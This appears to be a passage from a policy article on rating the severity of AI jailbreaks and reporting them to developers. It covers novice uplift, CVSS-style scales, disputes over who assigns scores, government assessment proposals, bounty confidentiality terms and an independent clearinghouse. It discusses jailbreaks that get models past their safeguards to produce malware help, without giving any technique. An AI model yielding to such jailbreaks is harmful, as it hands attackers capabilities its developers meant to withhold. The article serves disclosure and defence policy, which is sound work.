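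Severity ratings may give too little weight to helping novices. Anthropic describes capability gain in terms of whether the output speeds up experts or "only" helps novices, but there are many more novices. If a jailbreak raises the success rate of 10 experts from 50% to 60%, it adds one successful attack. If another raises the success rate of 10,000 beginners from 0.1% to 1.1%, it adds 100. The first is worse only if an expert's attack does more than 100 times as much damage as a beginner's. That is plausible for an attack on a power grid but much less so for stolen passwords. Most of the known malware cases involve people who already had some skill, which supports the emphasis on experts for now, but it will be harder to defend if AI agents take over the parts of an attack that beginners currently can't do. The Forum's ease-of-deployment score takes novices into account, but it can't raise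 a rating above the ceiling set by capability gain.

Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that organisations have misused those ratings to schedule repairs, although the ratings don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system matters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules with a method that considers such factors. The article also notes that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is quite different from jailbreaking an agent with access to a company's live systems. This difference matters less for malware requests, because the user can copy the code and run it anywhere.

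It also matters who assigns the score. A developer that admits to a severe jailbreak damages its reputation, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies contest severity even with an established testing organisation like FAR.AI. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, since Anthropic can choose low scores in the first place. Moving the scale to the Forum makes it less dependent on one developer, but the Forum's members are developers too. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent host, such as the AI scoring project of the security non-profit OWASP, of which the article's author is a founding member.

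CNAS wants the US government to assess jailbreaks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and run it on other companies' models. They would then judge how universal it is, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people can obtain it, and whether it keeps working beyond a single answer, in long conversations and agents' work. Trying variations on the Amazon technique could have helped show whether it was as limited as Anthropic believed. But a government can have its own reasons to exaggerate or play down a finding, so publishing the assessment would still be important.

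### Reporting jailbreaks to developers

Amazon could reach both Anthropic and the Treasury Secretary, but most researchers can't, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe few good options for them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. If a jailbreak also works on another company's model, it is unclear whether the researcher may warn that company. Developers may also prefer not to acknowledge reports, because a written record of a risk could help someone prove negligence in court.

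Confidentiality is legitimate because publishing a working jailbreak before a fix exists would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected companies at any time. Developers would also publish their scoring rules, let an independent expert hear appeals, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025, according to the Forum's *Publications*, though outsiders can't easily tell how much they use it.

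In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive and score reports, alert all affected developers and the relevant authorities at the same time, and publish the findings after a limited delay. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. A coalition of university researchers has already released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the centre, but developers don't have to respond. In June, a clearinghouse could have given Anthropic and the government the same assessment before either had to act.

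Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to staff its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe ones, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, it says it will begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. These promises suit a model that runs on the company's own servers, where a new classifier can screen every user's next request. But the developer of an open-weight model can only release a safer version, and can't change the copies people have already downloaded. If a jailbreak works on those copies as well, delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't lead to a fix.
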